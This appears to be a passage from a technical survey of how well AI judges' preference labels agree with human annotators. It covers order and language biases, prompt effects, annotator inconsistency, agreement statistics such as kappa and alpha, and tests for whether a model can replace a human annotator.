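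Averaging the probabilities from the two orders doesn't exactly cancel the order effect. Ai and colleagues model the effect as a constant, δ, that raises the log-odds of the response shown first. If g is the log-odds of choosing the short reminder without any order effect, the judge's log-odds are g + δ when it comes first and g − δ when it comes second, so averaging the log-odds cancels δ. When the two probabilities are 0.70 and 0.40, this gives almost the same answer as averaging them, but when they are 0.95 and 0.45, it gives 0.80 instead of 0.70. *DIAL* (2026) points out that order sensitivity varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison, so one constant won't fit every pair. Its method estimates the order effect separately from the judges' agreement with people and carries the uncertainty from both estimates into the result.

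The order of the responses strongly affected early AI judges. Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, on pairs of summaries. When the two summaries were swapped, the large version picked the same position again for 18% of pairs, the small version for 21% and the extra-small version for 56%. In these cases, the large version picked the first position 94% of the time, while the two smaller versions picked the second 91% and 99% of the time. A correction for one model's position bias could therefore make another model's worse.

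Newer AI judges are still influenced by the order of the responses. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, collected choices on 27,734 pairs, with the order of the two responses randomised. A judge unaffected by order would pick the second response about half the time. GPT-5.1 did so 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. Claude therefore picked the second response about 22 percentage points more often than the first. Choices unaffected by order would split about evenly, so order must have decided at least 22% of Claude's choices. The minimum is 6% for GPT-5.1 and 4% for Gemini, but the true figures could be much higher, because biases in opposite directions on different pairs cancel out.

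Reversing the order of every pair avoids that cancellation. In the experiment by Ai and colleagues, GPT-5.4 chose the first version in 49% of its overall verdicts that weren't ties, so it seemed to have no order effect. But 13% of its verdicts on labelled advertisements and 23% on unlabelled ones changed when the researchers swapped the versions. Across all six questions and eight judges, 31.4% of verdicts changed. Grok 4.1 changed the fewest on average, at 24%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 44%. The versions differ only in the position and local wording of an advertisement, so the rates would probably be lower on pairs with clearer differences.

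Training a model specifically to judge doesn't necessarily make it less sensitive to the order of the responses. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) compares judges' overall accuracy with a "positional accuracy" and attributes the gap to response order. The gap was 8–24% for general models from outside providers and 10–45% for models fine-tuned as judges. Reward models had no gap because they score each response separately.

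### Prompts, reasoning and size in the PaLM 2 experiments

Lee and colleagues published their labelling experiments in 2023 and revised the paper in 2024. They tested prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each of three tasks and measured how often the large PaLM 2 model chose the same response as the human annotator:

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
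| Short instruction and reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instruction | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instruction and reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Short instruction and two worked examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |

Reasoning raised agreement by 0 to 1.4 points. Detailed criteria helped on summaries, where the instruction defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, but made little difference elsewhere. Worked examples improved agreement only on harmlessness. On summaries, eight examples reduced it from 77.4% to 69.8%. The researchers tried ten single examples in case they had chosen a bad one, and the best only matched the 76.1% they got with no examples. Most of the differences between prompts are small. With 3,500 pairs, the margin of error on a figure of 78% is about 1.4 points, although testing every prompt on the same pairs makes the comparisons somewhat more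 precise.

The AI judge agreed with people less often when the researchers sampled 16 explanations per pair and averaged the resulting probabilities. On summaries, agreement was 78.0% with a single explanation, written by choosing the most probable token at each step. With 16 sampled explanations, it fell to between 76.2% and 72.8%, with more random sampling giving lower agreement.

The judge model's size affected its agreement with people much more than the prompt did. On summaries, the large, small and extra-small judges agreed with people on 78.0%, 73.8% and 62.7% of pairs. Choosing at random would give 50%. Lee and colleagues suggest that order effects explain part of the decline, which fits the fact that the extra-small model picked the second response on more than half of the pairs.

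The researchers compared the judge's 78.0% agreement rate to an estimate by Stiennon and colleagues that people agree with each other on 73–77% of the summary comparisons, and concluded that the judge did well in absolute terms. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers kept only summary pairs on which the annotator was highly confident (1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale), while the human estimate covered the whole dataset. People probably agree more often on pairs where one of them is confident, so a comparable human figure would probably be above 77%. The researchers didn't apply this filter to the other two tasks, which may be one reason agreement there never exceeded 72.1%.

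These results are weak evidence about judges trained to reason at length, which became common only after PaLM 2. Longer reasoning hasn't eliminated order effects, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both reasoning models and gave contradictory judgments in the tests by Feng and colleagues. *LLMAdBench* doesn't show how much reasoning helps, because its prompt told the judges not to write a step-by-step analysis.

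The language of the responses can also change a judge's choice. Zhou and colleagues gave judges multiple-choice questions from a test translated into 14 languages, with one answer in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was also in English, which means they favoured English answers. The open models' accuracies were averaged over both answer orders, so position can't explain the bias in those models. Familiar wording explained only part of the bias, which remained when Zhou and colleagues compared answers that were equally predictable to the judge.

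### Several judges

Taking a majority vote among several judges can cancel out individual errors if those errors are independent. If three judges each match a person's choice on 70% of pairs and their errors are independent, the majority will match it on 78%. If the judges always give the same answer, the majority will match it on only 70%.

Current judges are much closer to always agreeing with one another. The three models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested agreed with people on 68–70.5% of pairs but with one another on about 82%. Because each pair has only two options, all three must have made the same choice on about 73% of pairs, and a majority vote on those pairs gives the same result as any one of the models.

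Ai and colleagues tested a vote directly and compared it with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that they trained with DPO on their annotators' choices. They used 80% of the conversations for training and the rest for testing. This table gives the share of human answers that each method predicted exactly, with ties as a third option:

| Judge | Labelled advertisements | Unlabelled advertisements |
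|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of the eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The vote did no better than the best single judge, partly because the judges weren't independent. Five of the eight, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, formed a cluster that agreed more with one another than with the other three (Mistral Large 3, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V4 Pro). With labelled advertisements, the average kappa was about 0.50 between two judges in the cluster and 0.34 between a judge in the cluster and one outside it. The average kappa among the other three was only 0.38, so they didn't form a second cluster.

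Seven of the eight AI judges preferred the advertisement at the end of the answer, whether or not it was labelled, so a vote among them can't correct that preference. People preferred a position late in the answer over the end when the advertisement had no label. The researchers estimated how strongly people and models preferred each of the four positions, with the scores adding up to 1. People gave the end 0.36 when the advertisement was labelled and 0.28 when it wasn't, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 0.85 and 0.69.

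The trained model had learned from the same group of annotators whose answers it was predicting, while the other judges had seen none of their answers, so its advantage doesn't show that a small model is a better judge in general. Some of its improvement came from learning when these people chose a tie. On unlabelled advertisements, it predicted 53% of their ties after training, up from 22%, while the eight judges predicted between 3% and 38%. Still, a few thousand human labels from the task itself improved predictions more than seven additional judges did.

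Panels of AI judges may work better when their members differ more. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families tracked human raters better than one large judge. It also cites a study in which two small judges gave nearly the same answers every time but correlated only weakly with human raters. Consistency is easy to measure without human labels, but it can't replace a comparison with them.

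### Who the annotators are and how they work

A human label depends first on whom the developer recruits. The annotators in *LLMAdBench* were English-proficient students and researchers at universities in the United States, Canada and China. The paper gives their number as 12 in one place and lists 32 and 30 annotators for the two conditions in another. The larger numbers fit the data better, because 32 people with a median of 49 comparisons each would cover about 1,570 pairs, and each condition had 1,548. The 18,576 human judgements amount to exactly one per question for each pair, so the AI judges were trying to predict one person's answer, which could be unusual, rather than a majority vote.

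Developers often test annotators before or during the work. Ouyang and colleagues selected contractors partly by how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. This can remove careless workers, but it also raises the agreement rate by design and may exclude people with different tastes. Ai and colleagues instead tested attention by asking annotators which version had the advertisement earlier and comparing the advertisement text they submitted with the original. They replaced answers that failed either check in a second round of annotation.

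Attention checks can't guarantee that people have enough time to read. Lee and colleagues estimated that a Reddit post and its two summaries average 304 words, which take about 75 seconds to read at a typical 240 words a minute. Bansal and colleagues' payment in 2024 covered about half that time for each worker. If their pairs were of similar length, workers either skimmed them or earned less than the intended wage. Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label costs $0.67, based on Google Cloud's per-word price for customers, and that an AI label costs $0.06 for two runs of GPT-4.

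Long sessions may also tire annotators. In *LLMAdBench*, the median annotator answered six preference questions about each of roughly 49 pairs, or nearly 300 questions. The researchers shuffled the tasks for each person, so any fatigue would affect different pairs for different people. The shuffling keeps fatigue from favouring one position for the advertisement, but fatigue may still make the answers noisier.

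Annotators' expertise limits which instructions a dataset can include. Ai and colleagues removed conversations that were too specialised for ordinary annotators, and Wedgwood and colleagues removed questions that had an objectively correct answer. Agreement rates from these datasets therefore cover everyday or subjective requests and may not apply to medical or legal questions. Lee and colleagues argue that trained human experts should set the standard in medicine, law and employment.

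People may be affected by order too, but group averages can hide it. The annotators in *LLMAdBench* chose the version on the left in 51% of answers that weren't ties. As with GPT-5.4, an average near 50% doesn't show that each person would make the same choice if the responses were swapped, and the people Feng and colleagues tested sometimes didn't. Wedgwood and colleagues found that people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, but the researchers shuffled the responses after people had labelled them, so the result would be about 50% whatever order effect the annotators had.

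Even attentive people can rank the same responses differently. Three raters ranked the responses of Lee and colleagues' trained models, and their agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7. With three raters, the average correlation between two people's rankings is (3W − 1)/2, which here is only 0.40 to 0.55. An AI judge tends to be more uniform. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people preferred stories by reasoning models 55.2% of the time, with large differences between individuals, while an AI judge preferred them in 59 of 60 pairs.

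### Whether a person has a preference to report

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that careful readers often have no preference to report, although recruitment and attention checks are based on the assumption that they do. Survey researchers have found since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and psychologists have found that people often form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues call answers given without an opinion "non-attitudes" and preferences formed while answering "constructed preferences". They distinguish both from mistakes in carrying out the task and from genuine preferences, which should stay the same after a delay or a change of wording.

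Their evidence comes from two datasets with scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. The researchers compared the scores that the same person gave to very similar items and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. They found such a difference in 20% of 683 comparisons in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms.

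In more than half of the PluriHarms comparisons, one request should be rated as more harmful than the other, so a difference of 15 points could be correct. For the requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of the differences were above 15 points and 17% were above 30, but these figures come from only three pairs of requests. For PRISM, the paper also reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with four-fifths of them differing by less than 15 points.

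One annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a friendly greeting, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges in PRISM. They counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes and 1 as a genuine preference that hadn't settled.

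In PluriHarms, one annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and a score of 0 to an equivalent request with different technical wording. The paper treats this as a constructed preference, but lack of expertise could also explain it. The second request mentioned maximising power output, and someone who knows little about reactors might take it for an ordinary engineering question. Better-informed annotators would solve that problem, but not the problem of the greeting.

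The inconsistency also affected the combined labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms annotators at the median for consistency, the more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of this filtering, but the results give it as the difference between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

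Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, so averaging over many people won't cancel their errors. The rating scale may explain part of this pattern. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can hardly produce a difference of 15 points, even if they rate carelessly, so they would count as both consistent and strict. Filtering out inconsistent annotators would then favour strict annotators over careful ones. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

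They argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. Demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained almost none of it, so a developer couldn't avoid it by recruiting different people. As a practical remedy, they suggest repeating a small number of items. But an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will pass a repeat test and still disagree with one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

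The results apply less directly to preference labels, because the annotators gave scores rather than choosing between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and are most concerned about contested judgements, such as harm, political neutrality and emotional support. They also accept that variation can be informative. Someone who would choose a response in 75% of contexts has a real but weak preference. An AI judge's token probabilities can express 0.75 in a single run, but a person's single click records either 0 or 1.

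Length and style can sway both kinds of label, and an AI judge may also favour text from its own model family. The other influences compare as follows:

| What changes | Effect on an AI judge's label | Effect on a person's label |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the responses | Swapping them changed 24–44% of verdicts in the tests by Ai and colleagues | No overall preference for left or right in the same study, but individuals may still reverse their choices |
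| Wording | Eight worked examples cut PaLM 2's agreement with people from 77.4% to 69.8% | 17% of scores for equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points in the data of Ghafouri and colleagues |
| Language of the responses | Most judges favoured English answers to English questions in the tests by Zhou and colleagues | Annotators can judge only the languages they read |
| Ability or expertise | Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to 62.7% between the largest and smallest PaLM 2 judges | A lack of specialist knowledge can make similar requests seem different |
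| Time or reasoning | Reasoning added 0 to 1.4 points of agreement for PaLM 2 | Low pay may not cover one full reading |
| Asking again | Averaging 16 sampled explanations cut PaLM 2's agreement by 2 to 5 points | One annotator scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 |

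## Measuring how far the two sources agree

People and AI judges both contradict themselves on some pairs when they label them again, so no judge can match every human label. To interpret a figure such as 72% agreement, a reader needs to know how often people agree with one another on the same pairs and how the researchers calculated the figure. The same labels can give very different figures depending on whether researchers compare the judge with one person or with a majority, how they treat ties, and whether they subtract the matches expected by chance.

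### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two sources give the same label:

raw agreement = (number of pairs with Z = Ẑ) / (number of pairs).

Suppose one response in every pair is really better, and each person independently picks it with probability 0.8. Two people agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they agree on 68% of pairs. A judge that always picked the better response would agree with any one person on only 80% of pairs. Raw agreement therefore understates how good the labellers are, and it doesn't show which of them is wrong when they disagree.

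It also includes luck, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the matches expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement of two unrelated labellers who each give every answer as often as the real ones do. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. If both labellers pick each side half the time, p_e is 0.5, so 68% agreement gives a kappa of 0.36 and 80% gives 0.60.

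Kappa can change a lot when labellers choose one answer much more often than the other. Suppose a strong model wrote every response A, a weak model wrote every response B, and two labellers each pick A on 90% of pairs. They would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, so a raw agreement of 86% gives a kappa of only 0.22. If the researchers shuffle which response they call A, nobody's preferences change, but chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.72. The higher kappa includes the labellers' agreement that the strong model usually writes the better response, while the lower one measures how well they agree about the exceptions, which matters more to a developer whose pairs come from a single model.

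Careless coding of labels can also hide agreement. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had people compare chatbot responses shown in varying orders. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows any number of raters and missing labels. With labels coded as A, tie or B, α was 0.03 for written responses, because two people who preferred the same response but saw it in different positions received opposite labels. When the researchers accounted for the order and counted a tie against a choice as a smaller disagreement than two opposite choices, α was 0.22.

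Bansal and colleagues gave half credit in 2023 when one labeller called a tie and the other made a choice, so a labeller that always answered "equal" would have scored about 65%. That labeller's three-way kappa, which treats A, B and "equal" as separate answers, would be 0, because its answers don't depend on the pair. But three-way kappa treats a tie against a choice as the same disagreement as two opposite choices. Weighted kappa solves both problems by giving half credit and correcting for the half-credit score expected by chance. If A and B were equally common, that chance score was about 57% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 55% for the fourth worker, so their 60.5% and 62.7% become weighted kappas of roughly 0.08 and 0.18. GPT-3.5-Turbo's many ties had made its agreement look closer to the worker's than it was.

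### Majorities and held-out people

Researchers often compare the judge with a majority vote, because a majority is less noisy than one person:

agreement with the majority = (number of pairs on which Ẑ is the majority's label) / (number of pairs).

In the example, a majority of three is right when all three people are right (probability 0.512) or exactly two are (0.384), so a flawless judge matches the majority on 89.6% of pairs. The same judge would score 80% against one person, 94% against a majority of five and 98% against a majority of nine. Two studies can therefore report very different agreement for the same judge just because they used different numbers of people per pair.

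A held-out comparison, like the one between GPT-3.5-Turbo and a fourth worker in the 2023 data, shows how often a person would have matched the majority of the others. In the example, the held-out person matches a majority of three others on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8% of pairs, almost 16 points below the flawless judge. The majority must exclude the held-out person's own vote, because including it in a majority of three would raise that person's score to 84%.

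A judge can beat the held-out person without being a better guide to what any one person prefers. Imagine a dataset in which everyone prefers the same response on half of the pairs, while on the other half 60% of people prefer one response and 40% the other, purely as a matter of taste. The judge always picks the more popular response on the divided pairs but makes a mistake on one in ten of the unanimous ones:

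| | Matches a majority of three | Matches one person |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 76.5% | 76% |
| AI judge | 77.4% | 75% |

The AI judge agrees more often with the majority label than with individual people's labels. If 60% of people prefer one response in a pair, a majority vote among three people favors that response about 65% of the time. A judge that picks the more popular response therefore matches the majority label about 65% of the time, but disagrees with 40% of individuals.

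The example with 80% accuracy also assumed that people make their mistakes independently. They don't if they share a bias. Suppose that on one pair in five the worse response is longer and more impressive, so that each person picks the better one only 20% of the time, and that on all other pairs each person is right 95% of the time. Everyone is still right on 80% of pairs overall, but the other figures change:

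| | Independent mistakes | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 68% | 86% |
| A majority of three is right | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| A held-out person matches the majority | 73.8% | 90.2% |
| A flawless judge matches the majority | 89.6% | 81.5% |

With the shared bias, people agree more, their majority is right less often, and the flawless judge scores almost 9 points below the held-out person. A judge that always made the choice most people make would match the majority on 97% of pairs. Agreement statistics can't show whether people agree because they share a bias or because they are right. That takes evidence from outside the labels, such as questions with checkable answers.

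*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy it is to mix up these measures. A language model wrote arguments for banning single-use plastics, and 288 people each picked the more persuasive argument in 10 pairs drawn from a pool of 50. Two people judging the same pair agreed 56% of the time, which corresponds to an α of about 0.12. GPT-5-mini, the AI judge, matched the majority's choice on 72% of pairs.

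The 56% is one person's agreement with another, while the 72% is the judge's agreement with the majority of nearly 60 people, so the judge's lead over a single person was probably less than 16 points. If two people agree on a share a of pairs, one person matches the majority of a large group on between a and ½ + ½√(2a − 1) of them, which here is between 56% and 67%. The judge's lead was therefore between 5 and 16 points. Even that range is uncertain, because the 72% is 36 of 50 pairs and its 95% interval runs from about 58% to 83%.

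### How many pairs a comparison needs

For a share p measured on n pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 pairs and a rate near 60%, that is about 4 points. The two-point gap between the fourth worker and GPT-3.5-Turbo in the 2023 data is smaller than that, so it could be due to chance.

Because the judge and the person label the same pairs, researchers can compare them more directly by looking at the pairs where only one of them matches the gold label. If that happens on 40% of 500 pairs, the margin of error on the gap between their scores is about 5.5 points. Researchers would need about 3,800 pairs to reduce the margin to 2 points, and four times as many to reduce it to 1 point, which is the size of the gap between 65% and 66% in AlpacaFarm, a 2023 simulator of human feedback. A small gap in a small sample doesn't show that the judge is as good as a person,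 because the sample could have missed a real difference.

### A rule for replacing an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether an LLM judge may replace a human annotator. The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same sample, usually 50 to 100 items. The researchers set aside one person, j, and calculate for each pair the share of the remaining people who chose the same label as the judge and the share who chose the same label as j. Whichever of the two has the higher share gets a point, and both get one if the shares are equal. Their average points over all pairs are the advantage probabilities, ρ_judge and ρ_j.

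The researchers then test whether

ρ_judge > ρ_j − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the fact that an AI label is cheaper. They use a paired t-test, repeat it for each person in turn, and adjust the results for having run several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, with smaller values if the people agree poorly.

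The value of ε can decide the result. In the paper's experiments, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost none did when it was below 0.05. If three people are each right 80% of the time, a judge with accuracy q trails a person by 0.6 × (0.8 − q) on average. Given enough pairs, the judge passes if its accuracy is above 63% with an ε of 0.1, 55% with 0.15, or 47% with 0.2. At the expert setting of 0.2, even a judge that tossed a coin would eventually pass. It would need thousands of pairs to do so and would usually fail with 100, so small samples offer some protection in practice.

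Another assumption is that the people's collective answer is the right target. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge always predicts the majority vote and has an advantage probability of 1. In the example with the shared bias, that judge would be wrong on 18.5% of pairs.

They rank judges by the average advantage probability, which they describe as the chance that the judge is as good as or better than a randomly chosen person. It looks high partly because the judge gets a point for every tie. Bamberger and colleagues report 0.841 for GPT-5-mini. Based on their other figures, a judge choosing at random would have scored between 0.66 and 0.72, and the average person, likewise compared with GPT-5-mini, roughly between 0.68 and 0.79. Their participants also judged only 10 pairs each, fewer than the 30 required for the t-test.

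Skewed labels can also make the measure misleading. On a dataset of summaries that experts scored from 1 to 5, Mistral-7B had the highest advantage probability of six models, although the correlation between its scores and the experts' was only 0.12. The experts gave a 5 for factual consistency 89% of the time, and Mistral-7B was the only model that gave 5s about as often.

The test also requires the same people to label the same items, which rarely happens when crowdworkers each do a few tasks. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's α before and after. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, α falls by no more than 10% of the gap between the all-human α and 1.

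This rule is stricter. In the example with independent mistakes, α among people is 0.36 and may fall to about 0.30, so a judge needs an accuracy above 72% to pass. But the rule still rewards shared mistakes. In the version with the shared bias, a flawless judge would lower α from 0.72 to 0.64 and fail, because the rule allows a drop of only 0.03. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors the judge shares with people. They also advise against using it when α among people is below 0.2, because in their simulations a judge giving random answers began to pass when α was below 0.1.

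The test could be checked against known answers on one dataset, in which people had labelled photographs of objects and animals. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right (here they were right on 94% of the photographs), but preference labels have no known answers to check it against.

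### How many people a reliable label needs

Every comparison above depends on how noisy the human labels are, which Broukhim and colleagues measured. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two chatbot responses, and had 94 people score the responses on a slider from 1 to 100. About half of the people read the responses and the others heard them in a synthetic voice, so each response got about nine scores in each form. They then estimated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than between raters or from noise.

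For written responses, the correlation was 0.24 for one rater (95% interval 0.17 to 0.30) and 0.74 for the average of about nine (0.65 to 0.79). The researchers describe the reliability of one rater as poor, of three or four as moderate, and of nine as close to good. A standard formula, r_k = k × r_1 / (1 + (k − 1) × r_1), gives the reliability of the average of k raters from that of one. It predicts 0.49 for three raters, 0.56 for four and 0.74 for nine, and reaching 0.90 would take 29. At the 17 cents per label that Bansal and colleagues paid in 2023, nine labels would cost about $1.50 per pair.

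These figures are for scores, but the α of 0.22 for written responses suggests that choices were no more reliable. A gold label from three people is still quite noisy on pairs like these. This noise matters most in a test set, where it lowers every judge's score. For training, a developer may do better to label nine different pairs once each, since a reward model can average out some of the noise across pairs.

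Adding raters makes the label more repeatable for that group of people in that setting, but the label may not hold elsewhere. Broukhim and colleagues had one group read the 100 exchanges and another listen to them. The two groups' average scores favored the same response in only 53 exchanges, hardly more than chance, even though the words were the same and each group's averages were fairly reliable.

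### What recent validations report

The intervals for the two percentages in the last column follow from the number of pairs:

| Study | Task and sample | Agreement among people | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues | Better of two conversations; 120 pairs, 3 experts | 66% raw | GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% (59–76%) |
| Bamberger and colleagues | More persuasive argument; 50 pairs, 288 people | 56% raw | GPT-5-mini matched the majority on 72% (58–83%) |
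| Broukhim and colleagues | Scores for 200 written responses; about 9 people each | 0.24 for one rater (0.17–0.30) | GPT-4o's average score was 14.3 points from people's average |
| Omar and colleagues | 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video; up to 300 items each | α from 0.01 to 0.90 | Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset |

GPT-4o failed the alternative annotator test on the conversations, as did the other five models when prompted without examples. GPT-4o still matched the majority about as often as the experts matched one another. The data couldn't support a firm conclusion because each pair had only about two expert labels, so setting one expert aside usually left a single person to compare with instead of a majority. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators for that reason. The models tested also date from 2024.

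The experiments by Omar and colleagues included newer judges, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. The outcome depended more on the dataset than on the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Choosing the best prompt for each judge raised the total number of passes from 71 to 95. Some of that increase probably comes from giving each judge several attempts at the same items, so a developer should choose the prompt on one set of pairs and run the test on another.

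The judges' results on persuasion were very different from GPT-5-mini's. All 11 judges failed on a dataset of persuasiveness judgements, where α among people was 0.31 and replacing one person's label with a judge's lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.18. Bamberger and colleagues tested one judge on one topic, and they limit their claim of good alignment to that case. On datasets in which people chose between generated images, videos or voices, α among people was 0.12 or lower, so passing there would be weak evidence that a judge had learned what people prefer.

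Some validations compare rankings of models instead of labels on pairs. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a model to talk with dementia patients, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its caregiving above that of every other model they tested. Ten annotators, six of them caregivers, also preferred it to the models they compared it with. Agreement on the best model helps in choosing a model, but it's a weak test of agreement on individual pairs. If a person and a judge each prefer the same model's response on 60% of pairs, they could agree on as few as 20% of the pairs, and would be expected to agree on 52% if their choices were unrelated.

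An average over all annotators can also hide a group that the judge represents poorly. Omar and colleagues ran their test on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, where the annotators fell into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed on the pooled labels, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed with Latinx annotators.

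## What people and AI judges disagree about

If an AI judge agrees with people on 70% of pairs, that rate doesn't explain the disagreements on the other 30%. A developer needs to know the cause to choose a fix. More labels help if the disagreements are noise, and a better prompt may help if the judge misses mistakes, but neither helps if the judge favors different qualities than people do.

### Four causes of a disagreement

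People and AI judges may disagree because the two responses are almost equally good. If one reminder reads "Friday's meeting is now at 3 pm" and the other "Friday's meeting has moved to 3 pm", each labeller chooses more or less at random, so two labellers will disagree about half the time.

People and AI judges may disagree because the instruction is unclear. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Someone asked, "Whats 1 + 1.. 11 right?" One response treated the 11 as a joke, and the other corrected it. The human label favoured the correction, but a labeller who read the question as a joke could reasonably have chosen the playful answer.

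People and AI judges may disagree because one of them misses an error. For example, if the warmer of two reminders wrongly gives the time as 3 am, a person skimming for tone might choose it while the AI judge detects the mistake. The judge may also accept an invented statistic that an expert would spot.

The two labellers may also disagree because they weigh the same qualities differently. For example, they may agree that one reminder is shorter and the other warmer, but only one labeller cares much about brevity.

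A few extra labels can help tell these causes apart:

| Cause | If the same labeller answers again | If several people answer | What reduces the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equal responses | The choice often changes | They split about evenly | Averaging more labels, or allowing a tie |
| Unclear instruction | The choice is fairly stable | They split according to how they read it | Rewriting the instruction |
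| A missed error | The choice is stable until someone points out the error | Careful readers tend to side together | Showing both labellers the error |
| Different weights | The choice is stable | They may split, or unite against the judge | Agreeing on which quality comes first |

The most useful extra labels are answers to narrow questions, such as which response gives the right time and which is shorter. If a person and a judge answer these differently, one of them has probably missed something. If they give the same answers but still choose different responses, they are probably weighing the qualities differently. Many disagreements have more than one cause. Disagreement caused by an unclear instruction also looks much like a difference in weighting until someone rewrites the instruction, because a labeller who takes a question as a joke will give humour more weight.

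### Measuring which traits each source favours

Asking narrow questions about every pair is expensive, so researchers often look for patterns across a whole dataset. They list traits that might matter, mark which response in each pair shows more of each trait, and count how often each source chose that response. *Feedback Forensics*, an online tool for analysing preference labels, does this with a language model that marks the traits. For each trait it reports relevance, the share of pairs to which the trait applies, and accuracy, the share of those pairs on which the label favours the response that the trait would predict. It then combines them:

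strength = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5) × relevance.

Strength is 0 when the trait predicts nothing, 1 when it applies to every pair and always predicts the label, and −1 when the label always goes against it. Here are invented results for 200 doubly labelled pairs:

| Trait | Pairs that differ on it | People chose the response with more of it | The AI judge chose it | Strength for people | Strength for the judge |
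|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 160 | 88 (55%) | 120 (75%) | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| More formatted | 100 | 55 (55%) | 70 (70%) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| More hedged | 40 | 16 (40%) | 22 (55%) | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| More confident | 60 | 42 (70%) | 39 (65%) | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The largest gap between people and the judge is for length. The judge chose the longer response on 32 more of the 200 pairs than people did, so they must have disagreed on at least 32 pairs. A small gap doesn't mean they agreed on most pairs. People and the judge chose the more confident response at similar rates, but they could have disagreed on as many as 39 of the 60 pairs, because they may have chosen it on different ones.

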